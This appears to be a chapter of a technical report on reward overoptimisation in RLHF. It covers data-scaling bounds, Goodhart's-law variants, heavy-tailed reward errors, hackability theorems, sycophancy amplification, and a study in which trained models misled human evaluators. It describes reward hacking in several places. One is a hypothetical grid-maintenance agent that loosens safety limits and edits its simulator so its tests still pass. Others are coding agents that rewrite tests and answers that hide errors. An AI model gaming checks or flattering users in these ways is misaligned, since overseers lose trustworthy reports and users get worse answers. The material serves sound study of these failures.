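This is the inequality from the KL argument with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. Choosing $t$ in the same way gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The logarithm arises because the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 1,000 draws averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million averages only 4.9. Noisy labels don't change the bound, because it is derived for a policy with perfect knowledge of every response in the dataset.

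This result depends mostly on the assumption that the rewards are independent. But if lawyers reliably prefer answers that cite the governing statute, a few hundred comparisons can show it, and the finding also applies to answers nobody has compared. The model allows for this only through $p$ and a loose reading of "response", and nobody can look up $p$ for a real task.

### How close a policy can get

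An upper bound might be far above anything a policy can achieve, so Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes close to it. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, they can completely rank 774 responses, which form 299,151 pairs. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the admissible ranked responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. This is best-of-n sampling with $n = e^K$, and its KL divergence is at most $K$.

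For large budgets the gain approaches

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

Ranking every pair spreads the comparisons over only $\sqrt{2M}$ responses instead of $2M$, which roughly halves the logarithm. Aouad and colleagues therefore describe the two bounds as within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of each other, which is right when $p$ is close to 1 or $M$ is very large. With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, however, the data limits differ by a factor of about 2.1.

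With noisy labels, the construction ranks each response by the share of comparisons it wins. The errors in this ranking shrink as the number of ranked responses grows, but the proof bounds them very loosely. If the label noise is about as large as the spread of the rewards, the bound guarantees a loss of less than one standard deviation only when the ranking covers around $10^{35}$ responses. For realistic datasets, the theorem still guarantees a gain of the right form, but with a much smaller constant. The case for the law under noisy labels therefore depends mainly on experiments.

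### Setting the KL budget

In practice, the optimisation budget $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. If it grows more slowly, the developer has collected information that the policy doesn't use. If it grows faster, the extra optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may exploit the reward model's errors.

The table shows the budget at which the two limits meet and the ceiling at that budget (in standard deviations of gold reward). It covers full overlap between prompts and an illustrative overlap of 1%.

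| Comparisons | Budget, p = 1 | Ceiling, p = 1 | Budget, p = 0.01 | Ceiling, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 | 4.1 nats | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.7 | 6.4 nats | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 |
| 15 million | 17.2 nats | 5.9 | 12.6 nats | 5.0 |

Without the overlap factor, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 25%. At about 30 cents per judgement, the rate in the AlpacaFarm study, the cost rises from $900 to $90,000. The same increase in data raises the ceiling more when little carries over between prompts, for example by 45% at 1% overlap.

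Since $p$ is unknown, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing one from scratch. Suppose a developer has paid experts to check and found that best-of-n works best at a KL divergence of 5 nats with 10,000 comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, the budget under the rule would be about 7.3 nats, because each tenfold increase in data adds $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The KL divergence for best-of-n is close to $\log n - 1$, so $n$ should rise in proportion to the number of comparisons $M$, and a developer who doubles the comparisons can double the number of draws.

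The theorem concerns the best policy available at a given KL divergence, so the rule doesn't transfer easily to PPO, which uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain.

The formula also treats all comparisons as equally informative, which they aren't. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, using readers' votes as the labels. On RMB, a benchmark of helpful and harmless answers, the model scored 76.7% when trained on StackExchange pairs and 59.5% when trained on Reddit pairs. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 75.0%, so judgements about mathematics answers carried over surprisingly well to other subjects. This is some evidence that the real overlap between prompts can be substantial.

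Wang and colleagues then trained models on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, the scale of the table's last row. As the data grew, test loss kept falling on pairs in which the worse answer contained a planted error or missed the question, but it showed no trend on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of those tests favour longer or richer answers, while more data made the models less sensitive to style. These results also measure test loss, whereas the formula describes gold reward after optimisation.

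### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with the setup from the previous section, in which a 70-billion-parameter gold model labels up to 300,000 comparisons for much smaller proxies. The 1,000 prompts came from users of a public chatbot comparison site, and about a third were about coding. A 4-billion-parameter reference policy wrote 600 responses to each prompt, and the gold model judged them in 300 separate pairs.

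The experiment enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. The smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covers only two prompts, and the largest covers all 1,000. The results therefore reflect the value of more varied prompts as much as the value of more labels. A developer who collects more judgements on the same few prompts may gain less.

For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any $n$ up to 8,192. They then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ across ten dataset sizes $M$, with four candidates for $f$. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the share of variation the curve accounted for ($R^2$) was 0.992 with $\sqrt{\log M}$, 0.990 with $\log M$, 0.803 with $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 with $M$. These fits are strong evidence against roughly linear growth in $M$, but they do little to distinguish the two logarithmic forms, as in several other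 settings. "Reweighting" means weighting the 8,192 responses to each test prompt by $e^{r/\tau}$, as the best policy under a KL penalty would.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | R² with √(log M) | R² with log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | noise-free | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion | noise-free | reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
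| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 4 billion | noise-free | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, but Aouad and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two in any of the four settings with that proxy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, their tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$. The abstract's claim of fits between 97% and 99% holds only for noise-free labels. With noisy labels, the fits range from about 95% to 96%.

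The two forms are hard to tell apart because their curves are nearly the same over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounts for about 99.8% of the variation in $\log M$, and the free constant $a$, which isn't in the theorem, hides much of the remaining difference. The choice matters more for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 to 15 million comparisons would add about 50% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000 on the fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, and about 63% on the $\log M$ curve. The constant also means that the 25% figure above is a property of the theoretical ceiling, not a measured result.

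Aouad and colleagues fit the height of the peak but report no similar fit for its position, so the rule that $K$ should grow like $\log M$ rests on the theory. They also located each peak with the gold reward, which a real developer doesn't have, so the measured gains apply to someone who already knows when to stop.

The range of optimisation is also limited to about 8 nats. The proof by Beirami and colleagues guarantees that this figure is accurate only if even the most likely response has a probability much lower than $1/n^2$, which here is one in 67 million.

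The gold rewards in the experiment were not normally distributed, unlike those in the model. Aouad and colleagues examined four prompts, and in all four the rewards had a longer tail on the low side. The formula still fitted, which suggests it doesn't depend on an exactly normal distribution.

A larger limitation is that they trained no policy, so the experiment doesn't cover the unfamiliar text that reinforcement learning can reach. They also used no human labels. The noise in their labels is purely random, so more labels can average it out, which isn't true of a disagreement between lawyers.

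### Why the theory has a ceiling but no decline

The theorem accounts for a gain that stops growing, but not for a gold reward that falls. The reason is the proxy that the proof uses. In the construction, each response's proxy reward is its *posterior mean*, the expected gold reward given everything in the dataset:

$$\hat r(i) = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid \text{data}]$$

A response that appears in no comparisons gets a score of exactly $\mu$. A response that won its only comparison gets $\mu + 0.56\sigma$. These scores can be wrong for a particular response, but they aren't too high on average, even among the responses the policy is most likely to pick. Any policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average gold reward. As the budget grows, the policy moves towards always picking the admissible response with the highest score, and both rewards rise together and level off.

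A trained reward model can give a high score to a response unlike anything in its training data, whereas the posterior mean would fall back towards $\mu$. A decline in the gold reward requires overrated responses like these, but random error alone isn't enough to cause one. Gao and colleagues showed that when the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does.

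The simplified model also leaves out the harm of moving away from the reference policy. In it, a response that nobody has compared is on average as good as the reference policy's own, so a policy that moves away for no good reason loses nothing on average. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that doing something uninformed is fairly safe, while strongly optimising an arbitrary objective usually ends much worse. They prove that, under this assumption, a very capable agent that maximises a proxy ends up worse off than it started unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. They also prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on the starting point if the optimisation is weak enough, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Their assumption is closer to the situation of a language model, whose reference policy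 already writes sensible answers while most possible strings of text are nonsense.

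## Why selection on an imperfect score misses the target

The theory in the previous section predicts no decline in gold reward because it assumes that the proxy gives unfamiliar responses an average score. Trained reward models overrate some of these responses, and whether the gold reward levels off or falls depends on the kind of error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four effects, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each. Answer length can illustrate all four. Suppose annotators compared answers about tenancy deposits that were 100 to 300 words long, and usually preferred the longer ones because they covered more of the tenant's situation.

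- The *regressional* effect comes from the difference between the proxy and the goal. The top-scoring answer of ten is partly the best one and partly one that happens to be longer for no good reason.
- In the *extremal* effect, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. The reward model gives a 2,000-word answer a very high score, though few tenants would finish reading it.
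- In the *causal* effect, the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. The long answers were good because their writers knew more, and a policy that pads its answers gains the length without the knowledge.
- In the *adversarial* effect, someone games the proxy. A policy that can predict how the reward model grades might bury a mistake under extra paragraphs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists concealed errors, and tests rewritten by coding agents, among the known behaviours of this type.

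### Random error

The regressional effect has a simple formula. Let $X$ be a response's gold reward, $Z$ the reward model's error, and $S = X + Z$ the proxy reward. Assume that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. To find the average gold reward of responses with a given proxy reward, look for the number $b$ that makes $X - bS$ uncorrelated with $S$:

$$\text{Cov}(X - bS,\ S) = \text{Var}(X) - b\,[\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)] = 0$$

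This gives

$$b = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

For jointly normal variables, no correlation means independence, so $X - bS$ has the same average whatever the proxy reward is. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + b\,(s - \mathbb{E}[S])$$

Each extra point of proxy reward therefore adds $b$ points of gold reward on average, and the rest is noise. The table shows this for best-of-n sampling, with a gold variance of 1 and two levels of noise.

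| n | Proxy gain, noise variance 1 | Gold gain | Proxy gain, noise variance 3 | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 3.32 | 1.66 | 4.69 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.48 | 1.62 |

The noisier reward model produces the larger proxy gain and the smaller gold gain, so a developer who looked only at the proxy reward would choose the wrong model. But the gold gain must still rise with n in both cases, because $b$ is always positive. If a policy selects on the proxy reward alone, the gold reward rises by $b$ times the increase in the average proxy reward.

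Gao and colleagues showed that the formula also holds approximately for any noise confined to a narrow range. Random error can't explain why the gold reward falls in their experiments, but it may explain part of the gap between the gold and proxy rewards. They suggest measuring that part by how much more slowly the gold reward rises than the proxy reward early in optimisation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, calls the regressional effect the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here the correction is to multiply each response's excess score by $b$. This makes the forecast accurate but doesn't change which response wins, since every excess score shrinks by the same factor. The correction improves the choice only when some kinds of answer have noisier scores than others. Suppose a short memo scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25, and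 a long one scores 3 with a noise variance of 3. If the average score is zero and true quality has a variance of 1, the corrected scores are 1.6 and 0.75, and the short memo wins.

### Beyond the training data

The gold reward can fall only if the reward model's errors are related to quality in some way. The extremal effect is the simplest case. Suppose an answer's true quality is $4\ell - \ell^2/2$, where $\ell$ is its length in hundreds of words. Quality peaks at 400 words and returns to zero at 800. A reward model that fits a straight line to the quality of answers of 100, 200 and 300 words gives a score of about $1.7 + 2\ell$.

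| Words | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| 600 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| 800 | 0 | 17.7 |

For answers of 100 to 300 words, the reward model ranks every pair correctly, so held-out comparisons from that range reveal no errors. A policy that follows the score improves its answers as they lengthen to 400 words, then makes them steadily worse as they grow longer. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

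How soon a policy reaches answers that the reward model overrates depends on how often the reference policy writes them. If the reward model overrates 800-word answers but the reference policy writes one only once in a million attempts, best-of-64 sampling will almost never find one. Reinforcement learning can make such answers common, though a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy delays this.

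### Qualities the score leaves out

A proxy can also cause harm by omitting something the designer cares about, even if it measures everything it covers correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several attributes and an agent whose proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but a shared resource limits the total. They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

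Their example is a system that ranks content for users, but the same numbers can describe a legal answer of limited length. Suppose the answer's quality is the sum of its scores on four attributes: readability, number of authorities cited, whether those authorities are still good law, and practical advice. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The reference policy writes dry but sound answers, which score 1 on each of the first two attributes and 7 on each of the others. The proxy includes only the first two.

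| Readability and citations (each) | Current law and advice (each) | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The starting values are illustrative, but the rise and fall is the same as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation. Early on, giving up a little advice improves readability a lot. Once the two scores are equal, the trade is no longer worthwhile, but the policy keeps making it. In the simulation, all six ways of choosing two attributes out of four left the designer worse off than at the start.

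In this example the loss stops at 14.1 because no attribute can go below zero. The paper proves that losses can grow without limit if and only if two further conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to meet the second condition. The model also assumes that the agent continues until the proxy is as high as possible.

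The designer can avoid this loss by continuing to intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that quality improves at each step if the designer keeps changing the proxy to contain the attributes that are currently most valuable. The result requires an agent that wastes nothing and doesn't move faster than the designer can respond. In the example, the designer would have to change the proxy when the scores reach 5.

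A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so nobody deliberately leaves an attribute out. The model can still end up ignoring one, for instance if annotators rarely checked whether a case had been overruled. The resource constraint fits short answers well, but it fits less well when answers can be any length, because the policy can then add citations without cutting the advice, at least until the reader runs out of time.

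### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws, which describe financial returns, have heavy ones.

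Suppose a response from the reference policy has a proxy reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t \ge 1$. The average proxy reward is then 1.5. Now suppose a new policy produces responses above some high threshold $t$ with probability $10/t$, but keeps the same relative probabilities among responses on the same side of the threshold.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
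|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The average proxy reward rises elevenfold while the policy stays almost identical to the reference policy. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 150 nats. The policy can diverge so little because making a bad response a million times more overrated adds only a little KL divergence, so the policy can produce it a millionth as often and keep the same average.

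The gold reward gains almost nothing. If it is normally distributed, the bound from the previous section, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, limits the rise to 0.024 standard deviations at 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove the result for any light-tailed gold reward and any heavy-tailed proxy reward. The proof applies to language models because each step only adds a token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of quality.

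The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They consider failure more likely when the developer caps the KL divergence at a fixed value, because making the rare errors more extreme then becomes the most efficient way to raise the score.

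The same problem appears without any KL penalty. Suppose a policy keeps only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold, and the error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the kept responses returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises, because almost every very high score comes from a huge error. "Catastrophic" in the paper's title refers to losing the whole gain, not necessarily to doing worse than the reference policy. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept responses grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a stronger result for power laws. When the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top proxy scores.

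### What real reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The smaller reward model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts were approximately normally distributed. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

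Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also looked for text that Starling overrates, using a search method originally built to find prompts that break safety training. The highest reward it found was only about 2.2, and the text was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. That policy would raise average reward by about 0.02 or 0.03 (the figures in the paper don't quite agree). This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, because the KL divergence is large and the gain is negligible.

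These results are some evidence that catastrophic Goodhart doesn't occur in ordinary RLHF. But they come from two small, old reward models, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

In more recent work, Yang and colleagues saw the gold score fall under rubric-based rewards while the training score rose. Heavy tails can't explain this result, because rubric-based rewards can't exceed 100% and a bounded score can't have a heavy tail.

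Kwa and colleagues attribute the declines measured by Gao and colleagues to dependence between error and quality. One of their examples shows how little dependence it takes. Let true quality be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly. For middling answers, those with a quality between −1 and 1, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. The average quality of answers above a threshold is then:

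| Proxy reward above | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Quality rises and then falls by more than half, because most answers with a proxy reward above 3 are middling answers with large positive noise. The paper gives the limit at very high thresholds as zero, but it should be 1, because the best of the middling answers eventually dominate. With independent noise, quality would have risen without limit. A real reward model could behave like this if it scored excellent and terrible legal memos reliably but long, plausible, mediocre ones erratically.

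### A geometric account

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the decline without assuming any noise. They study Markov decision processes, which are simulated worlds with a finite number of states and actions. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces and corners. A policy's average reward is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore an arrow in this space, pointing in the direction that increases the reward fastest.

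In a two-dimensional example of what happens at a face, the true reward is the arrow (1, 0) and the proxy reward is the arrow (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees away from it. A policy starts at (0, 0) and follows the proxy arrow.

| Position | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches a face at (3, 4) | 5 | 3 |
| Slides along the face to a corner at (0, 8) | 6.4 | 0 |

If the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart and the policy starts inside the solid, the first stretch must improve the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue straight on, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this can lower the true reward. For a language model, the policy first makes changes that raise both the reward model's score and the expert's rating. When those run out, the remaining changes raise only one of the two.

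In the example, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy reward before the face and only 0.28 after it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a developer can use this slowdown to decide when to stop. If the true arrow is known to be within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's, the proxy reward is safe to follow while its gain per unit of distance stays above $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's arrow. Here the threshold is 0.8, so the policy stops at the face, where the true reward is highest.

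The experiments used grids, trees and random worlds of up to 512 states, with proxies made by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. That figure depends on how the worlds and proxies were sampled, so it isn't an estimate for language models. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of world. The rule is pessimistic because it has to guard against every true reward within the given angle of the proxy.

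The rule needs a bound on the angle, and its guarantee no longer holds if that bound is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgements. They also measure distance by how often a policy visits each state. A developer can only approximate this for a language model, because every partial text is a state.

### Why safe proxies are so rare

A developer might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never misleading. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

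"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always makes the same choice about each room. If the robot can act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, one time in ten, earns 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

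The general theorem says that on any set of policies with room to vary in every direction, including the set of all policies that can act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all equally. If the arrows for the two rewards don't point the same way, some direction goes partly along the proxy's arrow and partly against the true reward's. Moving a policy in that direction raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Considering only policies with nearly the best possible proxy reward doesn't help, because that set still has room to vary in every direction.

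Useful unhackable proxies are impossible over the set of all random policies, but they always exist over a finite list of policies if at least two of them behave differently. Language models fall between these cases. They choose words at random, but a network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent don't fill the space of all policies in every direction. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind allow useful unhackable proxies and others don't. Their theorem also assumes a finite world and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

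They describe their definition as arguably too strict, since one misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no training run would encounter it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts it with a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy. By that standard, a policy that has passed its peak but kept part of its gain hasn't hacked the reward, so the decline on HealthBench, where a policy lost a quarter of its gain, would not count.

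A small error in the proxy can also have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent with a final goal worth $M$ and an intermediate step that is worth nothing in itself. The proxy's only error is to give the intermediate step a reward of $M/20$. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If this wait brings the average reward from pursuing the goal below $M/20$ per time step, the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the intermediate step forever. A legal agent that gets a small reward for every document it files could have the same problem.

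### From a worse answer to a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues consider outcomes worse than a lost gain. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is the best result available to a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. The second is the result of maximising the best reward function that a designer could choose without such information.

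One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings, so the agent loosens the safety limits to reduce them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy score improves while the risk of a serious blackout grows. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

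The main theorem gives the minimum information that the proxy must carry about the true reward to avoid catastrophe:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises that uninformed reward function. $\text{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The number $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The factor $1/p$ arises because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes.

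With a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ equal to 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so that means at least 2.3 million comparisons, fewer than the 15 million pairs that Wang and colleagues used. If $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion comparisons, far more than in any preference dataset described so far. Marklund and colleagues think real cases are much worse, since specifying even one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. Nobody has measured $p$ or $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on both.

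It also depends on how much a judgement of one outcome reveals about others. The basic theorem assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of the others, so knowing that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. A second version relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes into the cells mentioned in the previous section. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, but they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all reachable or all unreachable. If instead each outcome is independently reachable with a probability of one in a million, and a cell contains ten million of them, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one, and the factor $1/p$ drops from a million to about 1. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Reward models also start from language models trained on vast amounts of human writing, which must contain a lot of information about what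 people want beyond what the comparisons provide.

The assumption that fits present systems worst is that the agent fully maximises a fixed proxy with full knowledge of its environment. Developers start from a reference policy that behaves sensibly, stop training after a limited number of steps, often penalise KL divergence, and normally freeze the parameters before release. They also revise their reward models between versions. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that frozen systems of this kind aren't explicitly optimising an objective once deployed, but leave open whether they might behave as if they were. The declines measured so far are losses of earlier gains in text quality, which fit the "Goldilocks" half of their theory better than the catastrophic half.

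Marklund and colleagues' theory covers rewards for outcomes, regardless of how the agent achieved them. A reward model that scores a legal memo scores the agent's action directly, and a bad memo does harm only if someone relies on it. An agent trained on whether it won the case or closed the deal is much closer to the setting their theory describes, especially if it works for a long time without supervision and can alter the records that determine its reward. They cite recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

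## When the expert judgements are themselves off target

A reward model that perfectly predicts lawyers' choices, for every prompt and every possible answer, also copies their mistakes, such as preferring a confident memo that cites an overruled case. Optimising against it can't lower the lawyers' ratings, so a gold-model experiment would find no overoptimisation. The answers can still get worse, because training moves the policy towards answers the lawyers overrate.

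### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of this effect. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the formula covers any behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Since the best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by $e^{r/\tau}$, the behaviour's frequency changes by

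$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,\ e^{r/\tau})}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\tau}]}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when responses that show it tend to have larger weights $e^{r/\tau}$, whether or not the reward model is accurate.

For example, a tenant might mention a false belief about deposits while asking for advice. The reference policy agrees with the belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80%. Judges choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one in 55% of comparisons, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. A reward model that fits these judgements exactly scores agreeing answers $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$ higher than correcting ones.

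| Penalty strength τ | Answers that agree with the false belief | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 93% | 1.27 |

Judges who were almost evenly split have produced a policy that nearly always endorses the mistake. The policy does this within 1.3 nats of KL divergence, far less than the budgets of 4 to 17 nats in the table above, so a KL limit would have to be very tight to prevent it.

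Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common as n grew, while on the rest it made agreement less common. The experiment can't separate annotator bias from reward model errors, because the team didn't check how the annotators would have judged the same answers.

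Some annotators may favour agreeing answers because they like a supportive tone, and others because they share the user's misconception and so think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Expertise should make shared misconceptions rarer, but a lawyer who missed a recent change in the law would still prefer the answer that states the old rule.

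### Wrong answers that are hard to check

An unbiased judge can still approve a wrong answer because finding the error takes too long. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used models with 7 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards, and two tasks with known correct answers. In the first task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote short programs.

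The researchers trained the policies with PPO. For 250 questions per task, they had people evaluate answers from before and after training. For the reading task, they hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. For the programming task, they hired 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had written an answer.

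The reading task had two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The reward therefore matched the evaluators' verdicts well, and most of the remaining gap was between those verdicts and true correctness.

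| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

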